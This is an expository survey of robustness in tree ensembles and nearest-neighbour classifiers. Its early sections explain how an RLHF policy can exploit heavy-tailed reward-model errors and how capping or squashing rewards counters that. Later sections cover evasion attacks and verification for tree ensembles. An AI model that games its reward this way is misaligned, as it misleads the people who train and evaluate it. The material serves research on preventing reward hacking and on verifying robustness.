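Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, compared a forest with a fixed oracle instead of another forest. The oracle was a separate model of activity against DRD2, a dopamine receptor. They used it to label 240 molecules built on just two basic structures, trained a forest of 200 trees on them, and had a generator maximise a score combining the forest's prediction, drug-likeness and low risk to the heart.

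The forest gave the 500 molecules with the highest combined scores an average probability of activity of 0.93, while the oracle gave them 0.50. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the forest could have overestimated by at most 0.50 on average. It overestimated the generator's molecules by 0.43, so the bound prevented hardly any of the error.

Nahal and colleagues then asked chemists to judge 50 generated molecules in each of three rounds and retrained the forest on their answers. With the most successful chemist, the average prediction fell to 0.84 and the oracle's score rose to 0.74. With two others, the predictions fell to about 0.80 but the oracle's scores stayed near 0.5. Those two had misunderstood the task, partly because the on-screen question was how much they would prioritise a molecule, not whether they agreed with the prediction. In simulated versions of the experiment, errors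 dropped after each update and rose again as the generator moved into new regions. The oracle is itself a model, so its score of 0.74 doesn't prove that the molecules work.

### When rare rewards dominate the average

Developers of language models face the same problem with learned rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with a high predicted reward. To keep the policy close to the original model $\pi_0$, developers usually maximise

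$$\mathbb E[U(\pi)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where U is the predicted reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with t > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

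They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an average reward above any chosen level and a KL divergence below any chosen positive level. In the proof, the policy raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These rare responses add at least about c to the average, because each has a reward above t. The table shows the resulting KL divergence for c = 10. The original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

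| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can gain 10 units of average reward with almost no KL divergence by producing an extremely overrated response once in 100,000 times. Its other responses stay the same, so the average true value need not improve. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that with a light tail, the gain in reward must shrink to zero as the KL divergence does.

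A bounded reward rules out the cheap gain. If U lies between 0 and 1, a response that occurs once in 100,000 times cannot add more than 0.00001 to the average. More generally, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that for any reward between m and M,

$$\big|\mathbb E_{\pi}[U]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[U]\big|\;\le\;(M-m)\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)} .$$

When the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the KL divergence is 0.02, the average reward can change by at most 0.1. The same inequality limits the change in the average true value V, but the limit is proportional to V's range. If V can lie between −100 and 1, the inequality guarantees only that its average falls by no more than 10.1.

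Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty towards zero raises the average true value without limit. The proof also assumes that U has a continuous distribution. They prove similar results for a simpler optimiser that accepts any response whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value grows without limit if the errors are independent and light-tailed and meet a slightly stronger condition on the tail. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it returns to the average of the original model.

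These results about true value need the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to fail in practice. They give an example with V normally distributed. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise it is zero. The error is light-tailed and zero on average for every V, but the highest rewards come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. However high the threshold, the average true value then stays near or below 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It is 1, because within the noisy range, responses with V close to 1 need the smallest error to pass.)

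If a proxy is bounded but the true value is not, the proxy's error depends on the true value, which violates the independence assumption. For example, if U cannot exceed 1, a response with a true value of 50 must have an error of −49 or less. The bound prevents the catastrophic case, but it also removes the guarantee that more optimisation brings more true value.

Kwa and colleagues give a related warning about clipping, which replaces any reward outside fixed limits with the nearest limit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. If its reward stops falling at a loss of €1 million, a loss of €100 million is no worse for it. Clipping does less harm when the original reward is only a stand-in for the real goal. For example, researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to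 between −1 and 1.

The limit must also apply to each response's reward. If developers average the raw rewards before squashing the average with a bounded function, a policy can still score highly through rare extreme responses. A reward of 1,000,000 once in 100,000 responses raises the average by 10, and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns an average of 10 into 0.99995, close to its maximum of 1. At that point, the policy can gain more by reducing its KL divergence than by improving its ordinary responses.

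To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two open models. The rewards looked light-tailed in most tests, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it does not rule out larger errors.

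Any reward model with a limit on text length is technically bounded, because it has finitely many possible inputs. But the bound helps only if it is low enough that rare extreme rewards cannot dominate the average.

### Reward ceilings in training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested low caps on the reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Another language model judged how often Gemma2-2B's responses were better than those it gave before this training. Without a cap, the predicted reward kept rising while this win rate fell. Capping the reward, for example by replacing every value above 5 with 5, lowered the predicted reward and raised the win rate. A stronger KL penalty had a similar effect.

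Responses that reach a ceiling all get the same score, however extreme they are, just as inputs in the top leaf of a tree do. The KL penalty then breaks these ties in favour of responses that are more likely under the original model. It plays the same role as the tie-breaking rule that chose the input nearest to the training data.

Fu and colleagues also compared several transformations of the reward after one pass through the training data. The table gives win rates on a public benchmark, adjusted for response length. A model no better than before would score 50%.

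| Reward used in training | Limits on the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | none | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | move during training | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference response | 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

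Clipping probably failed because its upper limit rose with the running mean, which increased as the policy learned to earn higher rewards. A non-extrapolating reward model's limits stay fixed until someone retrains it.

The sigmoid version did best, although it does not change which response has the highest reward, because a higher original reward always maps to a higher transformed one. Its benefit must come from how training proceeds. Beyond a certain point, further increases in the original reward barely raise the transformed reward, which leaves little reason to accept a larger KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also argue that the sigmoid helps the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future rewards, because very large rewards make that prediction harder. Consistent with this, the sigmoid helped less with an algorithm that has no critic.

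Bounding the reward was not always necessary. On a second dataset, training with the original reward collapsed for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but Qwen3-4B improved gradually with or without the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues add that the sigmoid had little effect on the best win rate reached during training. Its main advantage was that performance stayed high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. All the reward models in these experiments were neural networks with transformed outputs, so the results concern bounded rewards in general and do not show how a forest or tree would perform.

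### Rewards from a decision tree

Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, replaced the neural reward model with a single tree. People watch pairs of an agent's attempts at a task and say which they prefer. The method estimates a total score for each attempt from these preferences and spreads it evenly over the attempt's time steps. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of situations and actions, and its reward is the average score of the time steps in that box. If one attempt contributes 30 steps worth 0.8 each and another contributes 10 steps worth 0.2 each, the reward is (30 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/40 = 0.65.

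The reward tree is therefore a non-extrapolating predictor, and no single step can earn more than the best attempt's average score per step. But an agent can still collect the highest reward repeatedly. Suppose every flight people prefer begins with a short climb. The leaf for climbing then gets a high reward whether or not the climb is why people preferred those flights, and an agent could earn that reward at every step by climbing until the episode ends.

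More preference data can correct such an error. Bewley and Lecue focus their questions on attempts whose scores are uncertain or likely to be too high. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) ask people to compare each new attempt with earlier ones, then regrow the tree. If people dislike the endless climb, the average in its leaf falls.

Bewley and colleagues compared reward trees with neural networks on tasks in which an agent flies a jet in relation to another aircraft. They aimed to measure performance, robustness to scarce or corrupted preference labels, and how easily people can read the learned reward, but did not list resistance to exploitation as an aim. They found the trees broadly competitive with the networks, which is indirect evidence of such resistance, since an agent that badly exploited its reward would have performed poorly. But the comparison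 does not isolate the effect of the bound, and a steady supply of new preferences may have corrected errors in both kinds of model.

The trees had only about 20 leaves, so a person can read the conditions of the highest-reward leaf before training an agent on the tree. If that leaf includes every altitude above 3,000 metres, for example, the reader can see that an agent would earn the same reward at 30,000 metres and consider whether that is desirable.

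## How small a change to the input can flip a tree ensemble?

A tiny change to an input can often flip a tree ensemble's decision, because a tree's output jumps wherever a feature crosses a threshold. The training range limits the size of each jump, but to fool a classifier, an attacker only needs a jump from one class to the other. Searching for the highest score may move the input much further.

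Suppose a lender uses three trees with one split each. Each tree votes to approve an application if its own feature exceeds 0.50, and the majority decides. An applicant with features (0.52, 0.53, 0.90) gets all three votes. If the first feature falls by 0.02 and the second by 0.03, two of the three trees vote against approval, so the lender refuses the application. The vote was unanimous before the change, so the vote share did not show how close the applicant was to a refusal.

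A rule that averages the three features and approves above 0.50 is harder to flip. The applicant's average is 0.65, so even if all three features can change at once, each must fall by 0.15. The average depends on how far 0.90 lies above the threshold, whereas the third tree casts the same single vote for any value above it.

Larger ensembles can be just as fragile. The trees in a forest learn from overlapping data, so they often split the same feature at nearly the same value. If 100 trees split a feature somewhere between 0.49 and 0.51, changing that feature by just over 0.02 can cross all 100 thresholds. In data with hundreds of features, a small change to each feature can also cross thresholds in many trees.

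A forest's output jumps because the weights its trees assign to training examples change abruptly as the input varies. A Gaussian kernel average has the same output bound as a forest, but its weights vary smoothly with the input, so its output cannot jump.

### Four ways to measure the change

The robustness radius of a classifier f at an input x is

$$r_p(x)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x),$$

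where δ lists the change to each feature and p selects the measure of its size. The table gives the radius of the three-tree example under the four usual measures.

| Measure | Size of a change | Radius in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.05 |
| L2 | straight-line distance | 0.036 |
| L∞ | largest change to any one feature | 0.03 |

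L0 is appropriate when an attacker can rewrite a few fields completely, and L∞ when every sensor reading may have a small error. Robustness under one measure does not guarantee robustness under another. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found that retraining boosted trees against L0 attacks made them easier to fool under the other three measures.

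Any change that flips the decision gives an upper bound on the radius. A safety guarantee requires a lower bound, which comes from proving that no change below a certain size can flip the decision. A failed attack does not establish a lower bound, because a better search might succeed.

### Why one tree is easy and many trees are hard

For a single tree, the exact radius takes little work. Each leaf i is a box that covers an interval from $a_{ij}$ to $b_{ij}$ on every feature j. To reach the box, each feature outside its interval must move to the nearest end. Under L∞, the radius is therefore

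$$r_\infty(x)=\min_{i}\ \max_{j}\ \max\{0,\ a_{ij}-x_j,\ x_j-b_{ij}\},$$

where the minimum runs over the leaves that predict another class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, show that one pass through the tree is enough, so the time grows only in proportion to its size.

An ensemble's decision depends on the combination of leaves an input reaches, one per tree. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have about $10^{150}$ combinations, but many are impossible because the leaves' boxes do not overlap. The number that remain can still be enormous.

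Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so, like finding an ensemble's highest output, it has no known algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of m clauses, such as "a or not-b or c". Each clause becomes one tree, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. If every clause is true, the trees sum to m. A single false clause lowers the sum to at most (m − 1) − m = −1. Deciding whether any input gets a positive score therefore solves the puzzle, which means it is hard even to determine whether the other class can be reached at any distance.

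This result is about the worst case, and some ensembles are much easier. Chen and colleagues showed that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, an exact answer takes time on the order of $\min\{n^K, (2Kn)^d\}$. With only two or three features, the second expression grows slowly enough to be practical. Boosted one-split trees are also easy under L∞, because each tree uses one feature and the worst change to the input can be found one feature at a time.

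### An exact search

Kantchelian and colleagues compute the radius with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which the formulas are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Each test in the ensemble, such as "$x_4$ < 0.3", has a binary variable p that equals 1 if the changed input passes the test. Each leaf has another variable that equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf.

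Linear constraints then rule out impossible combinations. An input that passes "$x_4$ < 0.3" must also pass "$x_4$ < 0.5", so the first variable cannot exceed the second. The leaf variables in each tree must sum to one and agree with the tests on the path to the chosen leaf. Another constraint puts the sum of the chosen leaf values on the other side of the decision threshold. The program minimises the distance from the original input subject to these constraints.

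For the three-tree example, let $p_k$ equal 1 if feature k has fallen to 0.50 or below. Each tree has only one test, so separate leaf variables are unnecessary, and the L∞ program is

$$\min\ b\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_1+p_2+p_3\ge 2,\quad 0.02\,p_1\le b,\quad 0.03\,p_2\le b,\quad 0.40\,p_3\le b .$$

The solution is $p_1=p_2=1$, $p_3=0$ and $b=0.03$. Extra constraints can exclude inputs that make no sense. For instance, if three features encode a category, the program can require exactly one of them to equal 1.

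### A lower bound from overlapping boxes

Chen and colleagues avoid the full search by asking whether any change of size at most ε can flip the decision. They discard every leaf whose box lies further than ε from the input and connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a common region. So if a set contains one leaf from each tree and every pair is connected, some input reaches all of those leaves. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses the same graph, in which each such set corresponds to one possible output of the ensemble.

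Listing all the sets would give the exact answer but can take exponential time. A faster alternative is the sum bound described for boosted trees, which here adds up the values of the most harmful remaining leaves, one from each tree. If this total does not flip the decision, no change within ε can. This bound is often loose, so Chen and colleagues merge the trees into small groups, list the possible combinations within each group, and add up the worst combination from each. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take longer. Chen and colleagues repeat the test for different values of ε to find the largest they can certify.

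The table gives their average L∞ results for ordinary boosted trees, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. For the ten digits and the particle collisions, the exact averages come from 50 inputs because the program was slow. The other averages come from 500.

| Data | Exact radius | Lower bound | Time per input, exact | Time per input, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
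| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.6 s |
| Ten digits | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| Particle collisions | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |

If two classes meet near an input, any accurate model must change its decision there, so a small radius is not always a defect. But this does not explain the result for digits. A change of 0.011 is less than three of the 256 grey levels a pixel can have, and nobody would read a different digit after such a change.

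### How trees compare with other models

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, training them on 11,876 images of 28 × 28 pixels and testing them on 1,990. For each of 100 test images that every model classified correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would flip each model's prediction, under each of the four measures.

| Model | Test error |
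|---|---|
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth 4) | 0.25% |
| Random forest (80 trees) | 0.20% |
| Neural network (three hidden layers) | 0.25% |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% |
| Linear model, L1 penalty | 1.5% |
| Linear model, L2 penalty | 1.5% |

The boosted trees and the forest had the smallest radii under every measure, although they were among the most accurate models. The support vector machine, which scores an input with a weighted sum of kernel values, appeared to be the hardest to fool. The neural network and the groups of linear classifiers were about equally robust. Of the two linear models, the one with the L1 penalty was clearly more fragile because the penalty concentrates large weights on a few pixels.

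Kantchelian and colleagues found the exact smallest change for the trees, the linear models and the groups of linear classifiers. For the neural network and the support vector machine, they had to use approximate searches, which may have missed smaller changes and made these two models look more robust than they were. That cannot explain the whole ranking, because the trees were also less robust than the linear models, for which the search was exact.

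Researchers had attributed neural networks' vulnerability to small input changes to their locally linear behaviour. Trees are nowhere near linear, yet they did worse than the network, so local linearity cannot be the only cause. This ranking comes from a single two-class task and a network with only 150 hidden units, so it may not hold for other data or for modern networks.

### Faster searches

An exact search that takes an hour per input is too slow to test a model on thousands of inputs. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a faster search that starts from any input that gets the wrong class and works back towards the original input. Each step checks combinations of leaves that differ from the current one in a single tree, and moves to the one closest to the original that still gives the wrong class. The search stops when no such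 step brings it closer. On one digit model with 400 trees, it had about 368 candidates per step and ended after about 160 steps.

On the ten-digit task, this search took 0.24 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact program, and found changes 2.07 times as large as the smallest possible. On the particle collisions, it took 0.036 seconds instead of 52 minutes and nearly always found a change of about the minimum size. Two general-purpose attacks that use only the model's decisions found changes 8 and 14 times the minimum on the digits. Such attacks move in small steps along the decision boundary and get stuck easily, whereas changing a leaf can move the search across a whole box.

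A fast attack and a fast lower bound together can narrow down the radius without an exact search. For the digits 2 and 6, the average lower bound from Chen and colleagues was 81% of the exact average, and the average change found by Zhang and colleagues' attack was 149% of the exact average.

In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) speed up repeated attacks on the same model. They noticed that successful attacks tend to change the same few features. In their digit and web-spam examples, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the attacks. Their method therefore runs a few hundred attacks, finds the features that change most often, and allows later attacks to change only those. Because the other features are fixed, it can remove the tree branches that the input can no longer reach.

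Restricting the search to trimmed trees made it 7.7 times faster on average across ten datasets, and up to 35 times faster. Any attack found on the trimmed trees also works on the full ensemble. However, the restricted search can miss attacks. On average, it wrongly ruled out an attack in 6.4% of the cases where the full search found one. A slower version avoids this by running the full search whenever the restricted one fails.

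Cascioli and colleagues also found that forests take longer to attack than boosted trees. With the exact program and no restriction on features, the forest runs hit a six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets before covering all 10,000 inputs. This difference in computing time does not show that forests have larger radii.

### Do missing gradients protect trees?

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of the model's error, but a tree ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which combines several models to detect network intrusions, includes boosted trees partly because gradient-based attack directions against them are "largely uninformative".

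The searches by Kantchelian, Zhang and their colleagues don't use gradients, but they do need the trees themselves, so an attacker who can only query the model's predictions can't run them. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested three attacks that need only those queries, and two of them, ZOO and Square Attack, gave very different results. ZOO shifts each feature slightly and estimates a gradient from the change in the model's error. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the error.

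The accuracies below are averages over permitted changes ranging from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, the XGBoost model's average accuracy was 0.36 under Square Attack but 0.98 under ZOO, the same as without any attack. ZOO estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input, which nearly always stay within a region where the model's output is constant. The estimated gradient is therefore close to zero, and ZOO moves in a random direction. Giving it more queries did not help. ZOO did somewhat better against a random forest, lowering its average accuracy to 0.92, probably because averaging many trees makes the output change in smaller, more closely spaced steps.

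These figures come from single runs on 300 test cases. Many features in the phishing data take only two or three values, so some of the altered inputs would not match any real web address. But the gap between ZOO and Square Attack is too large to explain by chance, and it means a test based on estimated gradients can make a fragile model look almost perfectly robust.

Attackers can also use another model's gradient. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a small neural network to imitate the probabilities that XGBoost gave to network traffic. They used the network's gradients to alter inputs, then gave those inputs to XGBoost. They did the same with two other kinds of model, and in most settings the attack changed more of the original models' decisions than random noise of the same size. The attack could change every feature freely, so the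 results show a weakness in the models but don't prove that anyone could generate such traffic.

### Decisions that flip and flip back

Sometimes a steady increase in one feature flips the decision and then flips it back. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Any cut-off separates students with almost equal grades, but this case is suspicious because a higher grade leads to a worse result.

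They define a glitch by three inputs $x^-$, x and $x^+$ that differ only in feature i, with x in the middle. The output at x must be either higher than at both of the others or lower than at both. The glitch's magnitude is the largest α for which

$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{x_i^+-x_i^-}\ \ge\ \alpha .$$

If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the university's glitch has a magnitude of at least 1/0.1 = 10. A model whose output never changes faster than L per unit of input cannot have a glitch of magnitude above L/2, because the output must rise and fall within the same distance. Tree ensembles have no such limit on how fast their output changes. For example, if one boosted tree adds 1 above x = 0.500 and another subtracts 1 above x = 0.501, the sum has a glitch of magnitude 1,000.

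A glitch needs two different thresholds on the same feature. (The paper states that they must belong to two different trees, but a single tree that splits a feature twice can also output 0, then 1, then 0.)

Chandra and colleagues searched for glitches close to randomly chosen test inputs in ten models and found them in seven. In one of the seven, they searched near each of 2,200 inputs and found 34 glitches and 258 places where a small change could flip the decision. In 35 of those 258 places, nearby training examples had different labels, so a flip was to be expected.

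They then searched the whole input space of 15 models and found at least one glitch in each. But the search accepted any magnitude above 0.001, so some of these glitches may be ordinary relationships in which a feature's middle values lead to a different decision than its extremes. With features scaled from 0 to 1, an output that rises and falls by 0.001 over a feature's entire range would qualify if the decision also flipped and flipped back. The search near test inputs is better evidence of abrupt changes because it limited how far apart the three points could be.

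One glitch was in a model that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant. With all other features fixed, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as the average number of concave points on the cell boundaries increased slightly. More concave points usually indicate a higher risk, and three oncologists confirmed that the drop was an anomaly. But a search of the whole input space can return combinations of features that no patient has, so finding a glitch does not show how often it would affect a diagnosis.

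*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a network intrusion detector. As the researchers made larger changes to the attack records, XGBoost's F1 score first fell steeply and then partly recovered. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. XGBoost's score varied by about 38 points, compared with about 10 for a language model that read the same records as text. The researchers attribute the reversal to records crossing different trees' thresholds in different directions, though they inferred this from the shape of the curve.

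Finding glitches is as hard in theory as finding the smallest attack. Chandra and colleagues proved that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is deeper than four levels. Their tool extends Kantchelian's integer program by using three copies of its variables, one for each point. If a glitch existed, the tool usually found one within minutes, but its search for each model's largest glitch reached the 5,000-second limit on five of the 15 models. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not yet tested this.

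## What makes tree-based and nearest-neighbour classifiers robust to small changes?

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, kernel classifiers and forests all classify an input by a weighted vote among training examples. The examples' labels are fixed, so a small change to the input can flip the decision only by changing the examples' weights. How easily this happens depends on the data, the rule that assigns the weights, and how the model was trained.

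A large robustness radius alone does not make a classifier good, because a classifier that approves everybody never changes its decision, even when it is wrong. Researchers therefore measure astuteness at radius r, also called adversarial accuracy, which is the share of cases that a classifier gets right and would still get right after any change of size up to r. At r = 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

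### How many neighbours should vote?

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) proved that if k stays fixed as the training set grows, the robustness radius of k-nearest neighbours shrinks to zero wherever the labels are noisy.

Suppose that 90% of the payments around some input are legitimate and 10% are fraudulent, at random. With k = 3, a group of three neighbouring examples has a fraudulent majority with probability 2.8%. Among 106 separate groups, there is a 95% chance that at least one has such a majority, and an attacker only needs to move the payment there. With k = 11, the probability for each group falls to 0.03%, but about 10,000 groups give the same 95% chance. For any fixed k, the required number of groups fits into an ever smaller space around the input as data accumulate, so the distance to the nearest group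 with a fraudulent majority tends to zero. Accuracy is much less affected, and a single nearest neighbour still approaches 82% accuracy with this amount of noise.

The result changes if k grows at least about as fast as $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where n is the number of training examples and d the number of features. The average label in every neighbourhood of k examples is then close to its expected value, so an attacker cannot exploit neighbourhoods whose labels are unrepresentative by chance. Wang and colleagues proved that k-nearest neighbours then becomes robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more likely class, is robust. If we ignore a constant that the theorem does not specify, 10,000 examples with ten features would need about 960 neighbours. Wang and colleagues consider this too many for practical use, and they do not know whether fewer would be enough.

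The Bayes-optimal classifier, which is the most accurate possible, can be fragile. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) describes a case in which the more likely class alternates so quickly along a line that every input is within distance r of a point where the other class is more likely. The Bayes-optimal classifier follows the alternation, so its astuteness at r is zero. A classifier that always predicts the same class is right only half the time, but its astuteness is also 50% because its prediction never changes.

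### Nearest neighbours, kernels and histograms on separated classes

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri then take an easier case, in which inputs from different classes are always more than 2r apart. A classifier with perfect astuteness at r exists in this case, and the one-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches perfect astuteness as the training set grows. With enough data, almost every new input x has a training example of its own class within some small distance γ. If an attacker moves x by at most r − γ, that example is still within r of the new position, while every example of another class is more than r + γ away, so the predicted class does not change.

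Their general theorem puts a condition on the weights $w_i$ in the averaging formula. Draw a typical input X, let an attacker move it by up to a, and add up the weight on all training examples further than b from the new position x′. For every b > a > 0, this sum must vanish as the data grow:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{d(x',X)\le a}\ \sum_{i:\,d(x_i,x')>b} w_i(x')\Big]=0 .$$

When classes are separated, a classifier is accurate if distant examples lose their weight at the input X. To be robust as well, it must also make them lose their weight at every point an attacker can reach, including points where there is no data.

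A kernel classifier meets the condition if its bandwidth shrinks to zero and its kernel falls faster than any power of distance, as a Gaussian does. Suppose 10% of the training examples are at −1 and belong to one class, and the other 90% are at 1 and belong to the other. As the bandwidth shrinks, a Gaussian kernel puts the decision boundary at 0, halfway between them. The slower kernel 1/(1 + x²) also classifies both points correctly, but its boundary tends to −0.5. Even at that distance the larger class keeps enough weight to win, so the smaller class has half the radius it could have had. (The counterexample in the paper uses a kernel that stops falling beyond a certain distance. That classifier gets the point at −1 wrong even without an attack, so it fails on accuracy too.)

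A histogram classifier divides the input space into equal cells, splits every cell that holds too many examples, and takes a vote within each final cell. It resembles a tree whose thresholds are chosen without using the labels. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri place one class evenly between 0 and 0.25 and the other between 0.5 and 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 never contains an example, so the histogram gives it a default class, here the second. Moving an input at 0.24 by just over 0.01 is then enough to misclassify it. If the classes are equally common, the astuteness at 0.1 stays at 80% however much data there is. The nearest-neighbour boundary is close to 0.375, about 0.125 from the nearest inputs of either class.

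They also ran both methods on two interleaved crescents of points. As the training set grew, the nearest neighbour's astuteness at radius 0.1 rose to 1, while the histogram's astuteness settled at 0.5. More data made the histogram's cells smaller, which left more empty cells close to real inputs.

None of these methods can predict anything beyond its training labels, yet they differ greatly in robustness, so this limit on their outputs does not explain why nearest neighbours are robust. In the histogram example, a linear classifier with its boundary at 0.375 would be just as robust, even though it extrapolates without limit.

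The theorem does not cover ordinary trees and forests, because their splits depend on the labels. With one feature, a tree that puts its threshold midway between neighbouring training values would also choose about 0.375. With several features, the tree may split on a feature where the classes barely differ and ignore another where they are far apart.

### Removing training points that lie close to the other class

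Real classes are rarely so well separated, but deleting training examples can separate them. Wang and colleagues did this for a classifier that uses a single nearest neighbour. Their method keeps every example whose surroundings clearly belong to its own class, and removes as few of the others as possible. With 2,000 training examples and the settings in their experiments, a location clearly belongs to a class if more than 95% of its 157 nearest examples share that class. The method resisted attacks better than an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on two datasets with few features. On images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with 784 features and only 2,000 training images, it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary classifier under small attacks and more accurate under large ones.

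Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, simplified the idea into a method called adversarial pruning. The user chooses a radius r. The program deletes the fewest training examples needed so that no two remaining examples with different labels lie within 2r of each other. The user can then train any classifier on the remaining data.

For example, let r = 0.1, with class A at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.55 and class B at 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The class A example at 0.55 is too close to the class B examples at 0.5 and 0.6, so pruning only needs to delete that one example. The move needed to flip a nearest-neighbour decision at 0.5 then increases from 0.025 to 0.15.

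With two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set of examples to delete, in time proportional to $m\sqrt n$ for n examples and m connected pairs. With three or more classes the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

Suppose an input is at distance s from its nearest example after pruning. A single-nearest-neighbour classifier's decision then stays the same if the input moves by less than r − s, though that decision may be wrong. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that pruning followed by nearest neighbours or a fast-falling kernel approaches the best possible astuteness as the data grow, even if the classes overlap. There is no such proof for trees, which can still split a pruned dataset along a feature with a small gap.

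Yang and colleagues tested pruning with r = 0.3 on nine two-class datasets, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. They measured the average L∞ change needed to flip a correct decision and divided it by the average for the same model without a defence. The table gives the median ratio over the nine datasets. It also covers adversarial training, which adds altered inputs that fooled the model to the training data, with their correct labels.

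| Model | Adversarial training | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nearest neighbour | 0.83 | 2.59 |
| 3 nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Single tree | 1.11 | 2.37 |
| Random forest | 1.03 | 1.77 |

Adversarial training made nearest neighbours easier to fool, probably because some of the added examples were close to real examples of the other class. Pruning helped every model on every dataset, though the forest gained only 4% on one dataset. Yang and colleagues used exact attacks on single trees and the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, but an approximate search for the other two models, so the ratios for those two are less certain.

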